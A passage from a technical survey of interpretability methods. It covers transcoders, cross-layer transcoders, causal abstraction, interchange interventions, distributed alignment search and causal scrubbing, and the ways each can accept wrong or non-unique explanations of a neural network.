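Even so, transcoders for real models do badly on it. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means the two tables have the same pattern. The transcoder they examined most closely scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that were close copies of single neurons, and the remaining features alone scored only about 0.05.

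Part of the shortfall may come from using few features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active of the MLP's own neurons, these matched or beat the transcoder in the later layers, but evidently they didn't match the full MLP either. Most of the features that don't copy neurons also change when the transcoder is retrained from different random weights, which makes them poor candidates for parts of the network's mechanism. Even among a million features, only about 22,000 had a close counterpart in a second transcoder, and about half of those were copies of neurons.

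### When several steps become one

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears in layer after layer, which clutters traces of how a network reached its answer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one trace included a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition by letting each feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It reduced the seven steps to features in the first layer. But it also hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other, and the team that introduced the method in 2025 warned that the network itself might use this kind of reinforcement.

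*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to write out. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 for true or −1 for false. It decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network takes two steps:

1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a is true and b is false, for example, e is 1 and f is 0.
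2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four combinations for which the answer is "true", and wrote the results of both steps at once. Four others responded to pairs whose members were equal. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. In the network, the second step depends on the first, and cutting the connection between them stops the network from computing the answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and they included the second step.

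The sparsity penalty encourages this because it mainly penalizes active features. Once a feature is active in the first layer, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Some versions of the penalty also grow with the size of what a feature writes, but they usually measure the combined length of everything it writes across all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features that each write one such vector would add 4.

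A lookup table is feasible for 16 inputs, but 40 true-or-false inputs already have about a trillion combinations. In a language model, a lookup table might therefore need so many features that a transcoder would be more likely to represent the real intermediate steps. The researchers acknowledge that this may make their toy model unrepresentative, so they also looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models.

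In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder accounted for nearly all the influence on the predicted token, but with single-layer transcoders, all layers contributed to a similar degree.

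The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, where the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the explanation from the single-layer transcoders, some features favoured any form of "sell" and others favoured present-tense verbs, because the preceding words were a list of such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its explanation looked like pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up, which the model could not have memorised.

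This is good evidence that the verb features have a real effect and that the cross-layer account is incomplete. It doesn't show that the single-layer account is right, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement.

Later results from a larger model complicate the idea that computation collapses into the first layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token, and the division between layers was learned during training. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received the most features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its reconstruction difficulty would suggest, while the last layer received only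 0.9. They attribute the surplus in layer 3 to the ease of writing from early layers to later ones. The incentive to use early layers therefore seems to operate in this model too, but more weakly than in GPT-2.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, in two other cross-layer transcoders, that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is weak because a feature that several layers actually build together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

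One possible fix is to penalize a feature separately for what it writes to each layer, so that the penalty for writing to four layers would be 4 instead of 2. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were distributed. Another possible fix is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would limit how many steps a transcoder can skip, but it would also prevent the transcoder from representing concepts that persist across more layers.

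### Testing against a known answer

Researchers normally can't check whether a transcoder has found the right features, because they don't know what the right features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose features are known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to the output for any token. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the output when active. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are meant to find.

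Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so that both had room for the exact answer. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of 0.01, as a share of the output's overall size. To see whether it had found the right parts, the team matched each true value vector with the most similar vector in the transcoder and measured how closely their directions agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. For the key vectors, the average was 0.564.

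These scores are far better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions would score only about 0.24. But they are low for a transcoder that gets the output 99% right and could have represented every neuron exactly. The transcoder may have found the common neurons accurately and missed many rare ones, which count equally in the average but hardly affect the error. It would then describe the layer's typical behaviour better than you would expect from a score of 0.709, but describe unusual cases poorly.

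Korznikov and colleagues stress a more favourable comparison, with the SAE, which had an error of 0.038 and an average match of 0.465. The transcoder was better on both measures. They think that having to reproduce a computation, and not just its result, pushes transcoders towards the real features. In a further test that supports this, a transcoder trained with a different method had an error of 0.036, almost the same as the SAE's, but an average match of 0.559. So two models can reproduce a layer's outputs almost equally well while differing considerably in how much of its mechanism they recover.

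Two SAEs can reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly and still have different features. Suppose that each activation consists of two positive numbers, the first always larger than the second. One SAE could have a feature for each number and describe the activation (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Another could describe it as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both use two features and reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the network computes the two numbers separately, the first description is more faithful. But a penalty on the total strength of the features would favour the second, whose total is about 3.4 instead of 4 when every feature direction has length 1. Training with this penalty would then select the less faithful description, and improving the reconstruction could not correct that.

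### What unfamiliar inputs can reveal

Defenders of output tests can reply that many wrong mechanisms fail on inputs unlike those used to fit them. Changing one number in Olah's repeated input exposes the memorising feature. A reader of the cross-layer study suggested similarly testing its toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1, which might well make a lookup table fail. The same reader cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which implies that a weak output test should be replaced with a harder one.

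This is a good reason to test explanations on a wider range of inputs than researchers usually do. Wider testing works less well as a general solution, because someone has to choose the inputs. A language model accepts far more texts than anyone could try, and researchers may not think of the cases that matter most for safety. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure means the explanation has the wrong steps, because one with the right steps but slightly inaccurate numbers may also do badly on extreme inputs.

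Different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. One can multiply 23 by 14 by adding up fourteen 23s, or by adding 23 × 4 = 92 to 23 × 10 = 230. Both methods give 322, and they agree for every other pair of whole numbers. If a network multiplied perfectly by one method, an explanation that described the other would pass any test of the network's outputs, however unusual the inputs.

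Real networks rarely compute anything so perfectly, and their mistakes can be clues to the method they use. A network with a few dozen layers can't perform a thousand additions one after another, so if it used repeated addition, it would probably fail when both numbers were large. A more reliable network provides fewer such clues, but the methods would still respond differently to interference. Leaving out one of the fourteen additions gives 299, while leaving out the multiplication by 10 gives 92. Anyone who wants to repair or modify the network needs to know which would happen, and can find out only by examining or changing its intermediate computations.

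## Testing the internal steps by intervention

Two methods for multiplying 23 by 14 give the same product, but their results can differ if someone changes an intermediate step. Causal abstraction uses such changes systematically to test an explanation. A researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate values and decides which activations in the network hold each value. The researcher then changes a value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two still give the same output. Barez and colleagues name interventions of this kind and causal scrubbing as two popular ways to check causal claims about networks.

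Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the exact condition. For every input x and every intervention i on the network,

τ(network under i, run on x) = algorithm under τ(i), run on τ(x)

where τ translates activations, and changes to them, into the algorithm's terms. One can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, and nobody could try every possible change, so in practice researchers try a sample of changes and count how often the outputs agree.

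### Swapping one intermediate value

A researcher could set an activation to any number at all, but most numbers would mean nothing in the algorithm. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the new value from another input. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out, the inserted value is then always one that the network reaches on some real input. The procedure has four steps:

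1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at the chosen location.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but insert the recorded activations at that location and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable that the location supposedly holds.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base and source pairs on which the outputs agree.

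*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and holds a + b at some location L. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. The algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, keeps the 3 and returns 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network will also return 12 when its activations at L on the base are replaced with those from the source, although the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15.

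Now suppose that the hypothesis is wrong. The network computes a + (b + c), and L holds b + c. The swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 6, and the network returns 1 + 11, which is also 12. This pair of inputs therefore can't distinguish the two methods, but other pairs can:

| Base | Source | Prediction from (a + b) + c | Output if L holds b + c | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | Yes |
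| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 | No |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 5 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | No |
| 5, 1, 4 | 2, 7, 1 | 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 | 5 + 7 + 1 = 13 | Yes |

The wrong hypothesis has an IIA of 2/4, or 50%, on these pairs, while the same hypothesis would score 100% for a network that did hold a + b at L. Without any swaps, both networks add perfectly. The wrong hypothesis predicts correctly whenever a − c is the same in the base and the source, which is true for 6.7% of all possible pairs of inputs made from the digits 0 to 9. The same hypothesis about the same network can therefore score 50% or 6.7%, depending on which pairs a researcher tests.

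### Finding the location

The test requires a location for each variable, and single neurons often won't do, because one neuron can carry parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that determines whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. An obvious hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ holds the second. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, swapping the first input should turn the answer from false to true. But inserting the source's h₁, which is 0.60, next to the base's h₂, which is 0.94, gives a total of 1.54, and the answer stays false.

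The hypothesis fails only because it is about the wrong units. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If a researcher rotates it back, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which total 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this rotation, the algorithm passes the intervention test on every pair.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically in layers with hundreds of dimensions. It swaps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, which is a set of directions within the layer:

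new activation = base activation + P(source activation − base activation)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. DAS begins with arbitrary directions, makes many swaps, and uses gradient descent to adjust the directions until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. In the original method, the researcher chooses the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

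Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found one subspace for "the first two match" and another for "the last two match", with an IIA of 100%. They also got an IIA of 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the sentences differ by a single word. The variable there was whether one of the two words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

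The two perfect scores meant different things. The entailment subspace could be split into two parts, one holding the identity of the first word and the other that of the second. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the test would succeed even if the network had not yet computed the relation. The subspaces in the matching task could not be split into separate objects this way. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the subspace carries the information needed to determine the variable, but the network may not compute the variable until later.

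DAS can also find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a swap can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway. Suppose direction u is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer reads it. Direction v is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. If the source has u = 1 and the base has u = −1, swapping along the diagonal between u and v changes the base's (u, v) values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output now changes with the property, although neither direction normally carries it to the output.

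No real input produces the value that v has after this swap, even though the swap used only real activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this general problem. The restriction to rotations also matters because more flexible translations weaken the test, sometimes making it trivial, according to work by Sutter and colleagues cited in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026).

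### Scores between 0 and 100%

Real networks seldom fit a simple algorithm perfectly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and then used DAS at each of its 12 layers. Up to about layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers fitted better than those for the other two pairs, presumably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number when it processes the second. But none of the three hypotheses fitted well enough to be accepted as the network's method.

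One algorithm did score 100% IIA at every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the sum of all three numbers, which it returns unchanged. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it predicts the result of every swap correctly without describing any of the steps. An explanation that makes few claims can therefore easily get high IIA, just as it can easily get high output fidelity.

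Pîslar and colleagues also note that an algorithm with an IIA of 70% might be mostly right, or it might be completely misleading and still predict 70% of the swaps. In the addition example above, a hypothesis about the wrong pair of numbers reached 50% on four pairs. To address this ambiguity, they let different algorithms cover different inputs and leave the remaining inputs to the trivial model. They measure the strength of the combined explanation as the share of inputs it assigns to a nontrivial algorithm.

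They tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When every swap between covered inputs had to succeed, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. Some of the gain may come from selection, because they used the swap results to choose which inputs each algorithm covered. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly separates the inputs on which a hypothesis holds from those on which it fails, and uses the failures to improve the hypothesis. This separation seems more useful than a single percentage, since a hypothesis that works only for small numbers and one that works badly everywhere could have the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

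### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change what the algorithm would do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, makes only swaps that should change nothing important if the hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis specifies which components of the network matter and what feature of the input each one represents. A component's activation on one input can be swapped for its activation on another if that feature has the same value on both. Anything the hypothesis leaves out can be swapped for its value on any other input.

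In one of their examples, the input is a list of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B represents whether the second is above 3, and component D combines A and B to determine whether at least one of them is. Component C also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. The test starts from the output and works backwards:

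1. Pick a reference input at random, such as 5, 6, 7. At least one of its first two numbers is above 3, so D should represent "yes".
2. Pick a random input that also gives "yes" for D, such as 8, 0, 4.
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with 8, 0, 4 about the first number, such as 9, 2, 1. For B, pick one that agrees about the second number, such as 2, 1, 8.
4. Compute A with 9 as the first number, and take the other two numbers from another random input. Compute B with 1 as the second number, and fill in the rest in the same way.
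5. Compute C on any random input.
6. Compute D from these values of A, B and C, let the network finish, and score its output against the correct answer for the reference input.
7. Repeat this for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with the original network's.

D has now received a mix of activations from several unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, A still represents "yes", B represents "no", and D should give "yes" as before. If C did something important, or if A depended on how far the first number was above 3, the result would probably be worse.

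When one component feeds into several others, causal scrubbing can use a different input for each path. This allows combinations that ordinary swaps can't produce, but the number of paths and the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Chan and colleagues used causal scrubbing to improve an account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. A fairly detailed version, in which earlier heads attended to fixed positions on average, recovered 76% of the loss. They then noticed that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and that the head that normally attends to the previous token sometimes attends elsewhere. Leaving all of these heads unaltered raised the score to 91% but left their behavior unexplained. A more specific version, in which the heads that attend to copies act as if they attended only to the current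 token, scored 86%. Adding a simple rule for tokens near quotation marks and a few other special cases raised that to 89%.

The team was happy with a score of 91% but wanted to find a more specific hypothesis with a similar score. Causal scrubbing seems most useful when used this way, because a drop in the score led the researchers to behaviour they had overlooked.

### What each test accepts

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
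| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researcher swaps | The activations for one or more chosen variables | Every activation, as far as the hypothesis allows |
| What happens to the algorithm's values | They usually change | They stay the same |
| What should happen to the network | Its output changes as predicted | Its performance stays the same |
| Usual score | The share of predictions that are right | The average loss |

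Interchange interventions can confirm part of an explanation. In the addition example, a researcher can test whether L holds a + b without knowing how c reaches the output, because the network processes c normally. If an explanation omitted the path for c, causal scrubbing would replace c with a random number, and the network would get most sums wrong. Causal scrubbing is therefore the better test of whether an explanation is complete.

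Causal scrubbing is worse at checking what the algorithm does with its values. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never intervenes on the algorithm, and uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap. Suppose a network just adds three numbers, but someone claims that it also adds 1 to the sum. The wrong claim groups inputs the same way as the correct one, because lists with equal sums still have equal totals after adding 1. Causal scrubbing therefore permits the same swaps and gives both claims the same score. Under interchange interventions, the wrong claim's predictions would be off by 1 every time. Comparing its predictions with the network's ordinary outputs would also reveal the mistake.

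Causal scrubbing also has an equivalent of the trivial model, the hypothesis that every detail of every component's activation matters. This hypothesis always passes because it permits no swaps.

### Predicting outputs under altered internal states

Both of these tests score outputs, although researchers often present them as an alternative to judging explanations by outputs. The full definition of causal abstraction also compares the intermediate values after each intervention, but IIA leaves out that comparison. *PLOT* (2026) warns that a high IIA supports an explanation on the pairs tested without establishing exact causal abstraction. For example, suppose an algorithm for adding three numbers also computes a × b but never uses it. Any location the network ignores will pass the test as the place where the network stores a × b, because the swap changes neither the network's output nor the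 algorithm's.

Intervention tests cover a wider range of conditions than ordinary output tests. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just the share of ordinary outputs that the algorithm gets right. They also show that LIME's fidelity score fits the definition of approximate causal abstraction, with an algorithm that has only an input and an output. Ordinary output fidelity and IIA can therefore be seen as the same kind of measurement, except that IIA covers states that a researcher creates as well as those the network reaches by itself.

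Part of the dispute is therefore about which conditions an explanation's predictions must cover. A researcher who plans to edit the network needs predictions that hold when its internal states are altered. Others may care only about real inputs, and they could object that a swap often combines activations that no input would produce together. An explanation that fails only on such combinations might be adequate for their purposes.

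This objection has some force, but nobody can check all the inputs that matter, so an explanation also has to hold on untested inputs. An explanation with the right steps is more likely to do so, and swaps can expose wrong steps that ordinary inputs don't, as they did for the two ways of adding. How much a good score under swaps improves predictions on unfamiliar inputs is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how unnatural the swaps are.

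Researchers could also have a reliable way to change a model's behaviour without learning anything about how the model normally produces it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues discuss steering, in which researchers push activations in some direction to change what a model does. Steering can work through activations that have the same value on every real input. Interchange interventions on those activations would do nothing, because the source and base values would be identical.

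### A wrong hypothesis that recovers all the loss

Averaging the loss creates a specific problem for causal scrubbing. Suppose that a network should add a list of numbers, but always returns the sum plus 2. The last number in each list is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Someone proposes that the network ignores the last number. This is false, but the hypothesis allows the last number to be replaced at random. If the earlier numbers are 3, 5 and 4, there are four equally likely cases:

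| Real last number | Replacement | Correct sum | Network's output after the swap | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

The average error is (2 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 2. The original network's error is also 2, so the wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss whatever the baseline. In a quarter of cases, the swap happens to cancel the network's mistake, which offsets the cases where it adds to the mistake.

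Checking inputs one at a time reveals the problem, because the swap changes the output by 2 in half of the cases. That could not happen if the network ignored the last number. A researcher should therefore compare the network's output before and after the swap on each input, then average the sizes of the differences. These can't cancel, because a change in either direction counts against the hypothesis. Squaring the errors would also have shown that this hypothesis is wrong, since the average would rise from 4 to 6, but in other cases the changes in squared error could cancel too.

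Cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If this network added correctly, the four errors would be 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the average would rise from 0 to 1. Causal scrubbing with an average loss is therefore least reliable for tasks that a network does badly. Cancellation can also affect language models that do well, because nobody can predict every next token, so their loss could always be lower.

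Chan and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a game in which a model can either guess the last binary digit of a number's hash (a scrambled version of the number) or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1. In hard rounds, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one −20. A model that can't compute hashes should guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5, and answer "I don't know" in hard ones. If half the rounds are hard, it averages 0.25 overall.

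One false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing can then substitute any hard round whose answer is 1, or any easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half of the substitutes are easy rounds, and with those the model outputs 1, which is correct. Its average rises from 0 to 5 in hard rounds and falls to 0.25 in easy rounds, so its overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. This happens because the hypothesis contains the right answers, and causal scrubbing passes them to the model through the choice of substitutes.

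Checking individual inputs would also reveal this, because many answers change from "I don't know" to a guess, but it wouldn't reveal every false positive. Suppose that an induction head adds 10 to a token's logit, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. An explanation that includes only the induction head still predicts the total of 10 if the omitted parts contribute about 0 when they are run on random inputs instead. The output then stays the same on each input, even though the explanation omits two real effects.

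For such cases, Chan and colleagues propose having an opponent try to add details to the hypothesis. If adding a true detail changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis was incomplete. Here, adding the head that subtracts 3 would lower the predicted total to 7 and reveal the omission. This wouldn't help with the network that adds 2. An opponent could limit when the last number may be swapped, but the remaining swaps would still lower the error as often as they raised it, and the average would stay at 2. Researchers therefore need to check single inputs as well as look for missing details.

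### What happens inside a step

Even a test without cancellation can't distinguish parts that give the same output for every input. Suppose a hypothesis treats one part of a network as a single step that adds three numbers. The researcher can swap the part's output, but the hypothesis doesn't specify any intermediate values to swap, so the test would give the same result whether the part computed (a + b) + c or a + (b + c).

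The sorting programs show how much a hypothesis's level of detail affects whether it passes this kind of test. If we stop either program after one pass over 3, 4, 1, 2 and replace its whole list with the one it would have had after one pass over 8, 7, 6, 5, it finishes with 5, 6, 7, 8. The hypothesis that "the program holds a list, and the remaining steps sort it" therefore passes for both programs.

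Replacing only the last item is more informative. After one pass over 8, 7, 6, 5, both programs have 8 in last place, so 8 is the replacement. After one pass over the original list, bubble sort has 3, 1, 2, 4. Replacing the last item gives 3, 1, 2, 8, and the program returns 1, 2, 3, 8. At the same point, selection sort has 1, 4, 3, 2. The replacement gives 1, 4, 3, 8, and the program returns 1, 3, 4, 8. An account of bubble sort that includes the separate items therefore fails on the selection sort program.

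A hypothesis that passes at the coarser level can still be correct. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can simplify bubble sort by first leaving out the individual comparisons, then merging the passes, until only the map from unsorted to sorted lists remains. Each version is a correct abstraction of the program. But confirming that part of a network sorts or adds doesn't show that it does so in the most familiar way. Testing a more detailed hypothesis can check whether it does, though that test will still treat each of the hypothesis's smaller steps as a single unit.

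Causal scrubbing has a further difficulty, because Chan and colleagues allow researchers to rewrite the network before testing it, provided that its outputs stay the same on every input. Such rewrites are often harmless and useful. For example, a researcher can split an attention head's output into a predicted part and a remainder, then test whether the remainder matters. But the rule would also allow someone to rewrite a selection sort program as bubble sort, test the bubble sort explanation on the rewritten program, and get a perfect score. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. Researchers acting in good faith are unlikely to make such an obvious substitution, but they still have to use their own judgment to decide which rewrites preserve the steps they want to explain, because the test doesn't measure this.

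## How many explanations can pass an intervention test

Causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite a network before testing it. Researchers have a similar freedom with interchange interventions, because they have to choose the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be that simple.

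Philosophers met this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to run a program. Early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Chalmers responded by also requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match the structure of the program. Interchange interventions test for causal relations, but the triviality problem remains unless something limits which mappings are allowed.

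### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complex as one likes, any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so every layer still contains everything about the input.
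- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Since the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the remaining information. After a swap, the map converts the altered coordinates back into activations that lead the network to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

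In the addition example, the network computed a + (b + c), and the hypothesis was (a + b) + c. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 6, 5, 4 as the source, the hypothesis failed because it predicted 14 and the network returned 10. But if the layer retains some information about all three numbers, a complex enough map can identify both inputs and replace the base's a + b, which is 3, with the source's, which is 11. It can then choose activations that make the network return 14, such as those the network has on 6, 5, 3. The hypothesis passes, even though the map, rather than the network, added a and b.

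A map could exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps built from reversible neural networks. They used the indirect object task and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the two names. The Pythia language models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect for untrained models of every size, with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map reached nearly 100% IIA throughout training.

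They also returned to the small network that determines whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the separate match results were no longer available there. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so where the network appears to represent a variable can depend on the map. Even an untrained network scored over 80%.

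An untrained network preserves its input in scrambled form, and a powerful map can do the remaining computation needed to pass an intervention test. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences containing names that were not in its training data, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names, which is fairly easy to check. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn one from limited data.

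Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another way, but allowing any map makes it possible to confirm almost any explanation.

### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass an intervention test even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

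Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network combines and which neurons implement them. The network was small enough to search in two ways:

1. Starting with circuits, the team deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for logic gates that were consistent with each remaining neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.
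2. Starting with algorithms, they took just two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0 if both are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5 instead.

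As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately, as do two placements of the same algorithm. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a test on it rules out little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, which may leave room for fewer explanations, but it is also far larger, which may leave room for more. In a network that was larger than the logic-gate ones and distinguished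 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the explanations of a language model to find out which effect is stronger.

### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

The discovery that a swap can activate a dormant pathway led to a dispute about what such swaps show. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the effect with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

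(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so h₃ seems to carry the signal. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the base's hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would also give 5, but this swap leaves h₃ unchanged.

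Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched an MLP that earlier researchers had found to contribute little to the task, and separately searched the residual stream. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

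| What the team swapped | Reduction in the preference |
| --- | --- |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
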